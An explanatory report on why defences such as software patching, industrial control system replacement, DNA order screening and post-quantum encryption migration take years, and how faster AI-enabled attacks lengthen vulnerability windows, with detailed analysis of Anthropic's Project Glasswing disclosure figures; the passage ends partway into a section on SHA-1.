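# Defences that take years to put in place, and what earlier AI-enabled attacks would cost them

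## What makes a defence run on calendar time?

A calendar-bound defence is a protective measure whose completion date depends mostly on steps that faster AI does not shorten. For example, engineers who have corrected the control software of a power station may still have to wait for a planned shutdown before they can install it. Other examples are screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that nobody can simply buy the genetic material of a dangerous virus, and replacing the voice and video checks that banks use to identify customers, where AI-made imitations (deepfakes) can fool them. Such measures take months or years, and most of the work falls to plant operators, regulators, sellers and banks.

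Attacks follow a different schedule because they depend partly on what AI systems can do, which changes from month to month. When a new attack becomes practical before the defence against it is ready, people are unprotected in the meantime. That period gets longer or shorter if the date of either the attack or the defence moves without the other.

### The terms on one timeline

Hardening means changing systems or procedures in advance so that an attack fails or does less harm. An offensive capability is something an AI system can do that materially helps an attacker, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Its arrival date is the first date on which attackers can use it. The adaptation buffer, a term from Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, is the time between a capability's first demonstration at a leading developer and its arrival date. The vulnerability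 window runs from the arrival date until the matching defence is complete. Coverage is the share of systems, sellers or users that the defence has reached at a given date.

Suppose water companies spend three years replacing a vulnerable type of pump controller at a steady pace.

| Date | Event | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | The companies begin replacing controllers | None |
| July 2028 | A leading AI developer finds that its newest model can break into the old type | Half |
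| January 2029 | Attackers get a model that can do the same (the arrival date) | Two-thirds |
| January 2030 | The companies replace the last old controller | All |

The vulnerability window here is twelve months. Two-thirds of the controllers are never at risk from this capability, while the last one in the queue is at risk for the whole year, so the length of the window is of little use without the coverage. The example also assumes that the new controllers work, which may not hold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to make societies more resilient to AI as "uneven and largely untested".

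### Changing the AI, or changing what surrounds it

Much of the discussion goes back to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* by Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), which breaks the path from an AI system to a bad outcome into five steps. Somebody develops a capability, more people get access to it (diffusion), somebody uses it in a way that could do harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to a wider impact on lives, money or national security. Bernardi and colleagues call measures aimed at the first two steps capability-modifying interventions, because they change the AI itself or who can get it. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse certain requests, or release it in stages. Adaptation covers the later steps, and means reducing the expected damage while "holding fixed which AI capabilities are created and how they diffuse".

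The paper's running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a company's staff convincing, targeted emails to get at sensitive files. The company can make staff names and contact details harder to find, so that the attack is harder to attempt (the paper calls this avoidance). It can train staff to spot such emails, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, with a colleague's approval, so that an attempted attack fails (defence). It can leave false documents on its servers, so that whoever buys the stolen files cannot rely on them (remedy). Any of these measures counts as hardening if the company takes it before the attack.

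Bernardi and colleagues argue that controlling AI is not enough, largely because the cost of training a model of any given capability keeps falling. By one estimate OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020; two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3. A restriction on any fixed level of capability therefore has to cover more developers, and smaller ones, every year. Some of them will release models without safeguards, and users can remove the safeguards from others. Blocking a subject such as virology also hinders students and scientists. A companion essay by one of the same researchers, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, compares the situation to climate policy, in which governments both try to cut emissions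 and build flood defences. It also gives the example of road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and a change in attitudes to drink-driving.

That is encouraging about adaptation but less so about its speed, since cars had been on the roads for decades by then. The 2024 paper is mainly a way to generate options. It makes no claim about the merits of the measures it lists and gives no timetable for them. It does observe that societies took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood the harm. The general reasons it gives for such failures are a lack of shared understanding, weak institutions and poor international coordination, none of which sets a minimum number of years.

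Bernardi and colleagues also recommend staged release because it gives society more time to adapt. The value of a measure that changes who can get the AI may therefore depend on what other people do in the meantime. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) write in *Beyond Glasswing* that "a head start means nothing if squandered." The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) is an attempt to measure how well a society can adapt.

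### Where the time goes

Defences are slow to put in place for largely unrelated reasons. Some steps involve a physical process or legal procedure that takes a minimum amount of time whoever is in charge. Other steps go only as fast as the available skilled people can work. And sometimes no work is being done, because nobody has paid for the next step or thinks it urgent.

Fixed minimum times are clearest in industrial plants. NIST, the US standards institute, explains in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) that owners often cannot stop and restart the computers that run physical processes without affecting production, so they have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead. Both the vendor and the owner have to test an update thoroughly before it is installed, and some systems then need revalidation. The equipment typically stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared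 with three to five for office technology. Service life is less fixed than the other limits, because an owner with enough money can scrap a working controller early.

Legal procedure also sets minimum times. A US agency making a rule normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and sends the final text to the White House for review if the rule is significant, before publishing it. Comment periods usually last 30 to 60 days, and a major rule takes effect no sooner than 60 days after publication, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013). Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) adds that the statute sets no length for the comment period, though an executive order recommends at least 60 days, and that White House review generally ends within 90. Sixty days of comment, 90 of review and 60 of delay add up to about seven months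 from proposal to a rule in effect. But an agency that finds "good cause", such as an emergency, may skip the proposal and issue an interim rule that takes effect at once.

A shortage of skilled labour slowed an effort to clean up widely used software in spring 2026. The AI developer Anthropic gave about 50 partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws, and also used it to scan open-source programs itself. Within weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), flaws were being found faster than people could reproduce them, judge how serious they were, report them and design fixes. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some of the people who maintain open-source programs asked Anthropic to slow its reports down. Money eases this kind of shortage only slowly. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that even if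 hospitals and utilities raise pay for security staff, training skilled people could take years. AI may help more. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that it could answer technical questions for which procurement officials now need a scarce expert.

Some of the delay is just waiting for someone to act. According to Ee and Kraprayoon, hospitals, utilities and port authorities chronically underinvest in security, and got by because human attackers were scarce. Security vendors have little incentive to build products for such a small and fragmented group of customers. A budget decision could end this delay next week, but without one it can go on indefinitely.

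Real delays mix these causes, and a recent American rule is one example. In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which will require operators of essential services to report serious cyberattacks to the government within 72 hours. A report does not stop an attack, but it can warn the next target. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published its proposed rule in April 2024, missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and sent the final text to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The review was still pending on 10 November, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. By then, 31 months had passed since the proposal. The comment period, which the agency extended from 60 days to 90, and 40 days of review account for just over four of those months.

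Agency staff spent some of the remaining time working through comments, many of which asked for a narrower scope, a lighter burden and a better fit with other federal rules. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) mentions scheduling problems after a shutdown of the parent department. It is hard to tell from outside how much of the delay came from the amount of work and how much from the priority it was given, but more than two years of it was not required by any fixed minimum period.

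Only the fixed minimums are strictly calendar-bound. Many defences known for being slow seem to spend most of their time waiting, though that is a judgement from cases like these and nobody has measured it more widely. The difference matters because a plant's shutdown schedule may not change however alarming the threat becomes, whereas waiting can end as soon as someone with a budget becomes alarmed. Faster AI does not automatically end the waiting, so a defence that is mostly waiting is still calendar-bound in the looser sense.

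### What faster AI does to the two dates

Suppose AI progress doubles in speed from January 2027, for attackers and defenders alike. The water companies end up worse off. Attackers get their model in January 2028, a year sooner, but the companies still finish replacing their controllers in January 2030, because their pace depends on crews, deliveries and shutdowns. The vulnerability window grows from 12 months to 24, and two-thirds of the controllers are unprotected when it opens, instead of one-third.

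If AI had sped up all of the replacement work at the same rate, the companies would have finished in July 2028 and the window would have shrunk to six months. With these numbers, the window stays at a year if AI leaves a third of the work (12 of the 36 months) untouched and halves the other 24 months. If the fixed portion is larger, the window grows.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) make a more general version of this point about AI systems that help build better AI. Such automation could bring destructive capabilities sooner, while human and institutional responses may not keep pace. The paper leaves the net effect open, since offence and defence may not speed up equally and the order in which capabilities appear could favour either side. Rapid progress could also prompt policymakers to act, or rush them into rules that are too broad or unenforceable.

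Institutions can also shorten some of their procedures. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, faster progress favours attackers when bureaucracy is the defender's slowest step, but an organisation can delegate tactical decisions, or approve a product line once so that it can use each new release immediately. These shortcuts carry technical and legal risks that are not always acceptable, so some delay is likely to remain even with very capable AI.

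Some defences speed up with AI, and the best example is a company scanning code that it controls. It can find a flaw, write the fix, test it and ship it without waiting for an outside maintainer. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. Businesses using Anthropic's enterprise scanning tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the tool's first three weeks. Anthropic attributes that speed largely to the businesses fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually go through volunteers and a formal disclosure process. The delays return when a fix has to reach machines that belong to somebody else.

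### Why software, DNA orders and identity checks

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) names biological, chemical, cyber and deepfake threats as ones that companies and governments should prepare for. Repairing software, screening DNA orders and replacing weak identity checks each belong to one of those areas, and they are useful to compare because different people have to do the work. Owners have to install a software fix on every affected machine, and some of those machines run physical equipment. Sellers screen DNA orders before shipping the material, which is avoidance in Bernardi and colleagues' terms because it denies an attacker something the attack requires. A bank can drop a weak identity check on its own, but its customers then need another way to prove who they are, and they have to start using it.

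Partial coverage also gives different protection in each case. A software fix installed on nine-tenths of machines protects those machines from that flaw. But if only nine-tenths of DNA sellers screen their orders, everyone is still at risk, because a single seller that does not screen can supply a buyer the others would refuse. Identity checks fall somewhere between the two. A bank that has replaced its video check protects its own customers, but only if it has not left an easier route open, such as a telephone line on which a familiar voice is enough.

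## Why do known software flaws stay unrepaired for months?

Remediation is the whole process of fixing a software flaw, from confirming that it is real, through writing the corrected code, to installing and checking the fix on every machine that needs it. Several groups, mostly from different organisations, have to act one after another, so a delay in one group holds up everyone after it.

### One flaw, step by step

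By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found a serious flaw in wolfSSL, a library of cryptography code that other programmers build into their products. The library runs on billions of devices. The model also wrote a demonstration attack. Anthropic says the attack would have let someone forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and so run a fake bank site that looked legitimate to visitors.

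Once a model or a researcher has found a flaw, somebody has to confirm it. Anthropic has hired six outside security firms whose staff reproduce each problem, judge how serious it is and write a report. This work is slow even when the reported flaw turns out not to be real. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) recounts that in May the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, spent hours checking five findings that the model had labelled as confirmed and ended up with one flaw of low severity.

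The report then goes privately to the maintainer, the company or volunteers who look after the program's code. Many maintainers take a while to answer, and some never do. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) shows responses to 3,635 of its 5,087 reports by 2 November. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic takes an unanswered report to an outside coordinator after 30 days.

The maintainer has to understand the flaw, change the code and test that the change breaks nothing else. Anthropic's average repair time of two weeks for a serious flaw dates from late May, about six weeks after the project began. It can only include repairs finished by then, so the true average is probably longer.

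Developers usually fix the newest working copy of a program first, then have to carry the fix over to the older versions that people are running, and sometimes they don't. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) is an interview with a researcher who looks for fixes that exist in a project's working copy but are missing from a released version. When the flaw is in a library such as wolfSSL, every company that builds the library into a device must also put the new version into its own update. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, says that from the user's side a flaw is "only fixed when they download the update and install it" (quoted in iTnews, *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*).

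The last step is installing the update, which thousands of organisations must each do themselves. In a company, IT staff typically test the update, get approval and find a time to restart the machines. Some equipment cannot be updated at all. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* recommends updating internet-facing systems within 24 hours of an attack method becoming available, and automating approvals where an occasional outage is tolerable. Verizon, the American telecoms company, found that the median time to repair flaws attackers were already using was 43 days.

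Two weeks for the fix and 43 days for installation add up to about two months. This total combines averages from different sets of flaws and excludes the time spent waiting for someone to confirm the flaw or answer the report.

### The 90-day limit

People who find a flaw usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the maintainer privately, keep the details secret for a fixed period, normally 90 days, and then publish them whether or not there is a fix. Under the standard wording that Project Zero (2019) sends to vendors, a flaw becomes public at the deadline if there is no fix, or 30 days after the fix if there is one. For example, Project Zero reported a flaw in Apple's macOS on 30 October 2026, and its public list of reports, *Reporting Transparency* (2025), shows a deadline of 28 January 2027. If attackers are already using a flaw, the limit drops to seven days.

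Publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. The argument for it is that a vendor who could keep flaws secret indefinitely would have little reason to hurry, and its customers would not know to protect themselves in other ways. The threat of publication seems to work on vendors with staff to respond. Around the start of 2020, according to Security Magazine, Project Zero said that 97.7% of its reports led to a fix within its 90-day deadline. But that deadline applies to releasing a fix, and most of the people who have to install it face no comparable deadline.

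Both Project Zero and Anthropic decided in November 2026 that 90 days was too long. One reason is that someone else, possibly an attacker, is now more likely to find the same flaw, because if one model can find it, another probably can too. The other reason is the patch gap, the time between the release of a fix and its installation. Anyone who compares the new code with the old can see where the flaw was. That comparison used to take attackers a while, so Project Zero allowed users 30 days to update before it published the details. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that AI models have shortened the comparison so much that assuming no delay at all is now "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior." Silvanovich concludes that the old timetable is clearly insufficient. Project Zero is also finding several flaws a week in products where it once found a few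 a year, and negotiating with vendors over each one is becoming unmanageable.

If Silvanovich is right, releasing a fix temporarily leaves everyone who has not yet installed it worse off, so the 43 days matter more than the two weeks.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives maintainers 30 days to fix serious flaws and 45 to fix the rest, starting with flaws reported on 1 January 2027. If a maintainer doesn't respond within 15 days, Anthropic will contact an outside coordinator. It will publish full technical details 30 days after a fix, down from 45. The policy allows exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure systems, and for flaws in a shared technical standard, which several organisations may have to agree to change.

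A shorter deadline should help when a well-funded company has left a report unread. It helps much less when a project has two volunteers and forty reports, and may just mean that more of the project's flaws are published unrepaired. Anthropic acknowledges the added pressure and says it will include a suggested fix where it can. In mid-November it was also still withholding details of serious flaws that had passed the old 90-day limit, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days.

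### Installation before the AI surge

The best figures on installation come from Verizon's annual report on data breaches. The 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. Its figures on repairs cover 13,000 organisations and flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)'s list of flaws that attackers have used. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* reports that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. For the first time in the report's 19 years, exploiting a flaw overtook stolen passwords as the most common way into a victim's network.

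The median of 43 days makes the situation look better than it is, because it presumably covers only completed repairs. Organisations fully fixed far fewer than half of these flaws, so a median repair time for all of them could not be calculated.

Verizon blames the decline on the number of flaws. Tenable, a security company that supplied some of the data, reports in *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) that the number of catalogue flaws to fix rose by nearly 50%. If an organisation had 100 of them in the earlier year and fixed 38, it would have had almost 150 a year later, and fixing 26% of those would mean about 39 repairs. On this rough arithmetic, organisations made about as many repairs as before, and the extra flaws went unfixed. The percentages pool thousands of very different organisations, so this doesn't prove that the number of skilled people sets the pace of repairs,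 but it is what one would expect if it did.

The data end in October 2025, before the 2026 surge in AI flaw-finding, so AI did not cause this decline. The surge gave organisations more flaws to repair when they were already falling behind. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), CISA replaced the catalogue's fixed repair deadlines with a risk score in June 2026. That should help organisations choose what to fix first, but it doesn't increase their capacity to make repairs.

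### What happened to Project Glasswing's findings

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's clean-up effort using its Mythos Preview model, is the largest public test so far of what happens when software flaws become easy to find. Anthropic restricted access to the model, partly to allow time for repairs. Outsiders can see results only for open-source programs, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix their own products without reporting to Anthropic's dashboard.

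The May figures below come from Anthropic and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message that recorded the dashboard's first totals. The September figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), written for the security company VulnCheck. The November figures were still the latest at the end of that month.

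| | 22 May 2026 | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Candidates reviewed by people | 1,752 (only those the model rated serious) | – | 6,376 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws with a fix released | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Fixes as a share of reports | 6% | 18% | 12% |

By the last count, maintainers had fixed about 12% of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic reported. Dividing the fixes by the number of candidates gives 1.7%, but that badly understates progress because it includes candidates that nobody had reported to maintainers. A candidate is any crash or suspected flaw that the model produced before a person looked at it, and people had reviewed only 17% of them by November.

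Even the 12% figure makes maintainers look a little slower than they are, because more than half of the reports had gone out since the September count. The number of fixes grew by half in those two months, but the share of reports fixed still fell.

The May reports allow a better test, because their 90 days ran out in August. If all 421 fixes counted by September were for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers had fixed about a quarter of those flaws after three and a half months. On the same generous assumption, they had fixed 39% by November. The share of real flaws fixed may have been higher, because some of the 1,596 will have been false alarms or repeats. Anthropic had sent 1,129 of them without human review, usually because the maintainers asked for everything. The 39% is still far below Project Zero's 97.7%, although that figure comes from a time when there were far fewer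 reports, many of them to large companies.

Another backlog builds up before flaws are reported to maintainers. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of the reports sent to maintainers had been through the firms. Some of the difference is flaws that other people had already reported. Anthropic says much of it is real flaws that it has confirmed but not yet had the capacity to report. It also holds some reports back deliberately, because its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits it to seek agreement on a sustainable pace before sending any one project a large batch.

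### The dispute over the numbers

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) wrote in June that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, that there was "something fishy about the data", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. Anthropic had already offered three explanations for the low count when it published the May figures. Most of the reports were still well within their 90-day deadline, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. Fixes rose more than sixfold by November, which partly supports the first explanation. But the May reports are now long past their deadline and most still have no recorded fix, which leaves overloading to explain much of the delay.

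The secrecy is harder to resolve, because coordinated disclosure requires it. Anthropic partly addresses this with a public ledger that lists each finding as a hash, a code computed from the full description. When Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the code and check that the text hasn't been altered. Until then, outsiders cannot tell which program a finding concerns or whether it matters.

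Among flaws in the ledger that both the model and the maintainer had rated, Garrity found that the model called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Anthropic's own May figures support the criticism that the model overrates severity. The outside firms agreed with a high or critical rating in 62.4% of the cases they checked, and KIberblick notes that Anthropic concedes some maintainers find the ratings inflated. Inflated ratings delay repairs because maintainers use severity to decide what to fix first, and the label doesn't help them choose when nine in ten reports are marked urgent.

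Garrity's second complaint was that by September Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings from the ledger, more than the 202 it listed as fixed. VulnCheck's November follow-up, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), reports that withdrawals had reached 419 and duplicates had risen from two to more than 1,600. Garrity reads the duplicates as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic holds them back. This looks like a mistake, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own findings. A withdrawn finding is not necessarily wrong, since editing its description also creates a new entry and retires the old one.

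The duplicates still cause a problem, but a different one. In October Anthropic said that it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who wanted them. In November, after it stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings, the total was 3,225. Apparently about a third of the original reports should not have been separate reports, and maintainers had to work that out or wait for Anthropic to do so. A smaller figure from September better supports Garrity's point about outside discoveries. Eighteen of the published flaws turned out to have had a fix before Anthropic reported them.

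The dashboard and the ledger also give different counts of fixes. Between September and November, the dashboard's count rose by 208, from 421 to 629, while the ledger's rose by only 15, from 202 to 217. Garrity's statement that fixes have stalled therefore depends entirely on using the ledger. The dashboard counts every reported flaw for which the maintainer has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer ever replied. The ledger may lag because, under the 2026 policy, Anthropic waits about 45 days after a fix before it publishes details, but Anthropic's definitions do not reconcile the two counts. The dashboard figure seems the better measure of repair, though outsiders can check only the part of it that Anthropic has revealed.

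Anthropic also reports that 94.2% of the 6,376 findings the firms reviewed were real. That figure excludes reports that went out unreviewed, and it counts a flaw as real even if somebody else had already reported it or the maintainer decides it is not worth fixing. The results at curl were much worse. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 of them by early November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and Stenberg confirmed six as low severity. These results do not establish a general rate, because curl is only one project and is carefully maintained, so a scanner would probably find less in it.

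VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, as KIberblick points out, so it has some interest in a dramatic headline. Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment when the article appeared on 11 November. The dashboard's glossary and correction notes are the closest thing to a reply.

Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Garrity takes this as evidence against the dramatic claims made at the launch, but the number would be about as low if the project were working well. The project was meant to find flaws before attackers could use them, and a flaw normally enters the public catalogue after the software's maintainer has had a chance to fix it.

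### Firefox and the volunteers

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 Firefox flaws found with Mythos Preview as high severity, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026). Counting those from other sources, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April alone, more than the maintainers of several hundred open-source projects had fixed from Anthropic's reports by early September.

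Mozilla could do this because it controls nearly every step. It connected the model to its existing testing systems, which run suspicious inputs against the browser in bulk and discard repeats. Findings went straight into its own bug tracker, and its own engineers judged them, checked the fixes and put them into the next release. Firefox downloads updates automatically and most people only have to restart the browser to install them, so Mozilla didn't have to persuade thousands of IT departments to schedule the update.

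Pesoli and colleagues set out a simple account of the costs that helps to explain the difference:

*Cost per accepted fix = (generating candidates + checking them + preparing the fix + the maintainer's review and release) ÷ (number of candidates × share that are genuine)*

AI has greatly reduced the cost of the first item in the brackets. The cost of checking is the number of candidates multiplied by the hours each one takes and the checker's hourly cost, so a false alarm costs as much to check as a real flaw. At curl in May, one candidate in five was a genuine flaw, so Stenberg had to do five checks to get one fix. A vendor can automate some of the checking on its own code and pay people to do the rest. In open source, the work often falls to volunteers, who did not ask for it and have no budget for it.

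This is why some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Many were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-generated reports from other people, and had to fit Anthropic's good reports into the same few evenings. From 26 October curl stopped taking private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws and asked people to post them openly. In effect it gave up the secrecy of coordinated disclosure for those flaws, because handling so many in private took more work than it was worth.

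Anthropic's response has partly shifted the checking to maintainers. In October it launched a free scanner that open-source projects can ask to have run on their code, but the projects sort through the findings themselves. Those with enough staff may well prefer this to waiting for one of six firms. SecurityWeek also reports a $35 million fund for organisations that help maintainers. The money comes as credits for using Claude, which may speed up writing fixes but do not pay anyone to review them.

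Volunteers are not always slow, and they don't run all open-source projects. A company develops wolfSSL, for example, which by November accounted for 13 of the roughly 100 catalogued flaws that Anthropic had published from its project, including the certificate forgery. Careful reporting may also speed up repairs. KIberblick runs a small scanning project that checks each finding and attaches evidence before contacting anyone. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, and the maintainers have fixed 80% of them. KIberblick has an obvious interest in that comparison, and 120 reports are much easier to handle than 5,000, but the result suggests that maintainers will act fairly quickly on a short list they can trust.

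By contrast, Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). No other organisation had to confirm these issues or install the fixes, though many of the issues may have been minor and not all are comparable to a flaw in wolfSSL.

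## Why do old control systems and old encryption take years to replace?

Anthropic could fix its own systems quickly partly because it owned them. Owners of older equipment often can't do the same, and some devices have no fix at all. A water company may run its pumps with a controller whose manufacturer stopped writing updates years ago. A hospital scanner may depend on Windows 10, for which Microsoft ended normal support in October 2025. The owner can either replace the device or try to keep attackers away from it. Owners face a similar choice with old encryption, but on a much larger scale, because nearly every device that communicates relies on it.

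### Power stations, water pumps and hospital scanners

An industrial controller is a small computer that runs machinery, for example by closing a valve when a tank is full. Updates often have to wait for a planned outage, and some plants rarely have one. American nuclear reactors usually shut down for refuelling every 18 to 24 months. An update that can only be installed during refuelling waits 9 to 12 months on average if it comes out at a random time.

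Under the mandatory security standards for the North American power grid, an operator can leave a flaw unpatched for months and still comply. Operators of the more important systems must check for new security updates at least every 35 days. They then have another 35 days either to install a relevant update or to write a plan for limiting the risk without it.

If a controller prevents explosions or a medical device delivers a drug, someone also has to show that it is still safe after the change. How long that takes depends on how much of the safety function the change affects. The US Food and Drug Administration generally doesn't require new approval for a change to a medical device made only to improve security, but the manufacturer still has to test the change on each model, and the hospital has to take the device out of use to install it.

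Contracts also delay updates. An owner who installs an update before the manufacturer has approved it may lose the warranty or technical support, so most will wait. A manufacturer that has dropped the product or gone out of business will never approve the update.

The remaining option is replacement, and how long that takes depends on how long owners keep the equipment. Suppose a manufacturer stops selling a type of controller on the day somebody finds a flaw in it, and owners replace each controller only when it is 15 years old. If the controllers' ages are evenly spread on that day, a fifth of them will be gone after three years and half after seven and a half years.

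Small utilities may have nobody to do any of this. The US Environmental Protection Agency said in May 2024 that over 70% of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 did not fully comply with basic legal requirements on risk assessment and emergency planning. Some still used default passwords. Changing a password requires no outage, recertification or new hardware, so those utilities only needed someone to do it.

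*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, urges every organisation that uses business software to strengthen its defences "ideally in the next few months". It also asks Congress to fund local utilities and asks technology companies to help secure old control systems. A few months is plausible for securing passwords and office computers, but it is shorter than the gap between a nuclear plant's refuelling outages, so much industrial equipment can realistically get only stopgaps in that time.

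### Separating weak equipment from the network

The usual stopgap is to separate the weak device from everything that does not need to connect to it. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, advises operators of old industrial systems to prioritise this and to make sure they can reinstall systems quickly after an attack.

The operator first works out which machines need to exchange messages. It then puts firewalls between parts of the network and allows only those exchanges, so somebody who breaks into an office computer cannot send commands to a pump. The operator can also filter traffic before it reaches a single device, discarding any message that looks like a known attack.

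If the plant already has a suitable firewall, an engineer may be able to add a filter in hours. Separating a whole plant takes much longer, because staff have to buy equipment, trace undocumented connections, and sometimes wait for an outage to move cables. A mistake can block a message that the plant needs. The small utilities with the weakest equipment are again the least likely to have someone who can do this work.

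Neither measure removes the flaw. A supplier may still need a remote connection for maintenance, and a scanner still has to send its images to the hospital's records system. An attacker who takes over the machine at the other end of a permitted connection can still reach the old device. Filters are also less effective if AI makes flaws easy to find, because a rule that blocks one known attack may not stop an attack on a different flaw in the same device. Separation still helps, because an attacker who could previously attack the device from anywhere on the internet now has to break into another system first.

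### How a change of encryption works

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key (key establishment) and prove who they are (digital signatures). It depends on calculations that are easy in one direction and impractical in reverse. RSA, a method from the 1970s, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a very large number. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem and can use much shorter keys.

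A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems. Nobody has built one yet, but NIST has published post-quantum replacements that should resist it. The main ones are ML-KEM for key establishment and ML-DSA for signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

An organisation that wants to switch has to find every place it uses the old methods, including inside products it bought. It then needs new versions from its suppliers and new certificates (the digital documents that tie a key to an owner). Both ends of each connection must support the new method, so most organisations run old and new side by side for a while. An attacker can use forged signatures of the old kind until the receiving side stops accepting that kind.

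Replacing old encryption does not protect data that attackers have already copied. The US National Security Agency (NSA) says that adversaries already collect encrypted data, hoping to read it later. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, demonstrates this problem with a small program that exports encrypted files. After the program switches from RSA to ML-KEM, the old RSA key still opens a file exported the week before. Anyone who copied that file and later breaks the key can read it, however promptly the owner switched.

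This probably explains why the US government has set an earlier deadline for key establishment than for signatures. President Trump signed an order on the migration in June 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* lists the order's main dates, including a pilot project due by the end of 2027. According to *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*, a law firm's summary, the 2030 and 2031 deadlines apply to federal systems whose failure could have severe or catastrophic effects and to others that agencies designate as high-value.

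News reports disagree about the rest of the federal timeline. Otto (2026) writes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the order moved the deadline from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin (2026) write in *Feds* that agencies have until 2035 to finish, with earlier dates for important systems. The second account fits the narrower scope in the law firm's summary. The British dates come from the National Cyber Security Centre's 2025 guidance.

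| Target date | Who | What should be complete |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 January 2027 | US national security systems | New purchases use quantum-resistant methods |
| 2028 | UK organisations | An inventory and a migration plan |
| 2029 | Google | Its own migration |
| End of 2030 | US federal agencies | Key establishment in the most important systems |
| 2031 | US federal agencies | Signatures in the most important systems |
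| 2031 | UK organisations | The highest-priority migrations |
| 2035 | Both countries | Everything else |

Industrial equipment can stay in use well past these dates. A controller that a utility buys in December 2026 and keeps for 15 years will be in use until 2041. If nobody can update its encryption, the utility must scrap it early, miss the 2035 target or put a newer device in front of it to encrypt its traffic. The NSA gives a similar reason for its purchasing rule, warning that buying the wrong equipment now could mean costly hardware replacement later.

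Web browsing has adopted new encryption faster. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human traffic it carried used post-quantum key establishment. A handful of browser makers and network companies could make that change through automatic updates, much as Mozilla could with Firefox. The switch to post-quantum signatures had barely begun, and Cloudflare's figure leaves out industrial equipment and most traffic inside organisations.

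### How long earlier replacements took

SHA-1 is a hash function, which reduces a file of any size to a short fingerprint. A certificate authority vouches for a website by signing the fingerprint of the site's certificate. If somebody can make two certificates with the same fingerprint (a collision), the authority's signature on the harmless one also works on the fake.

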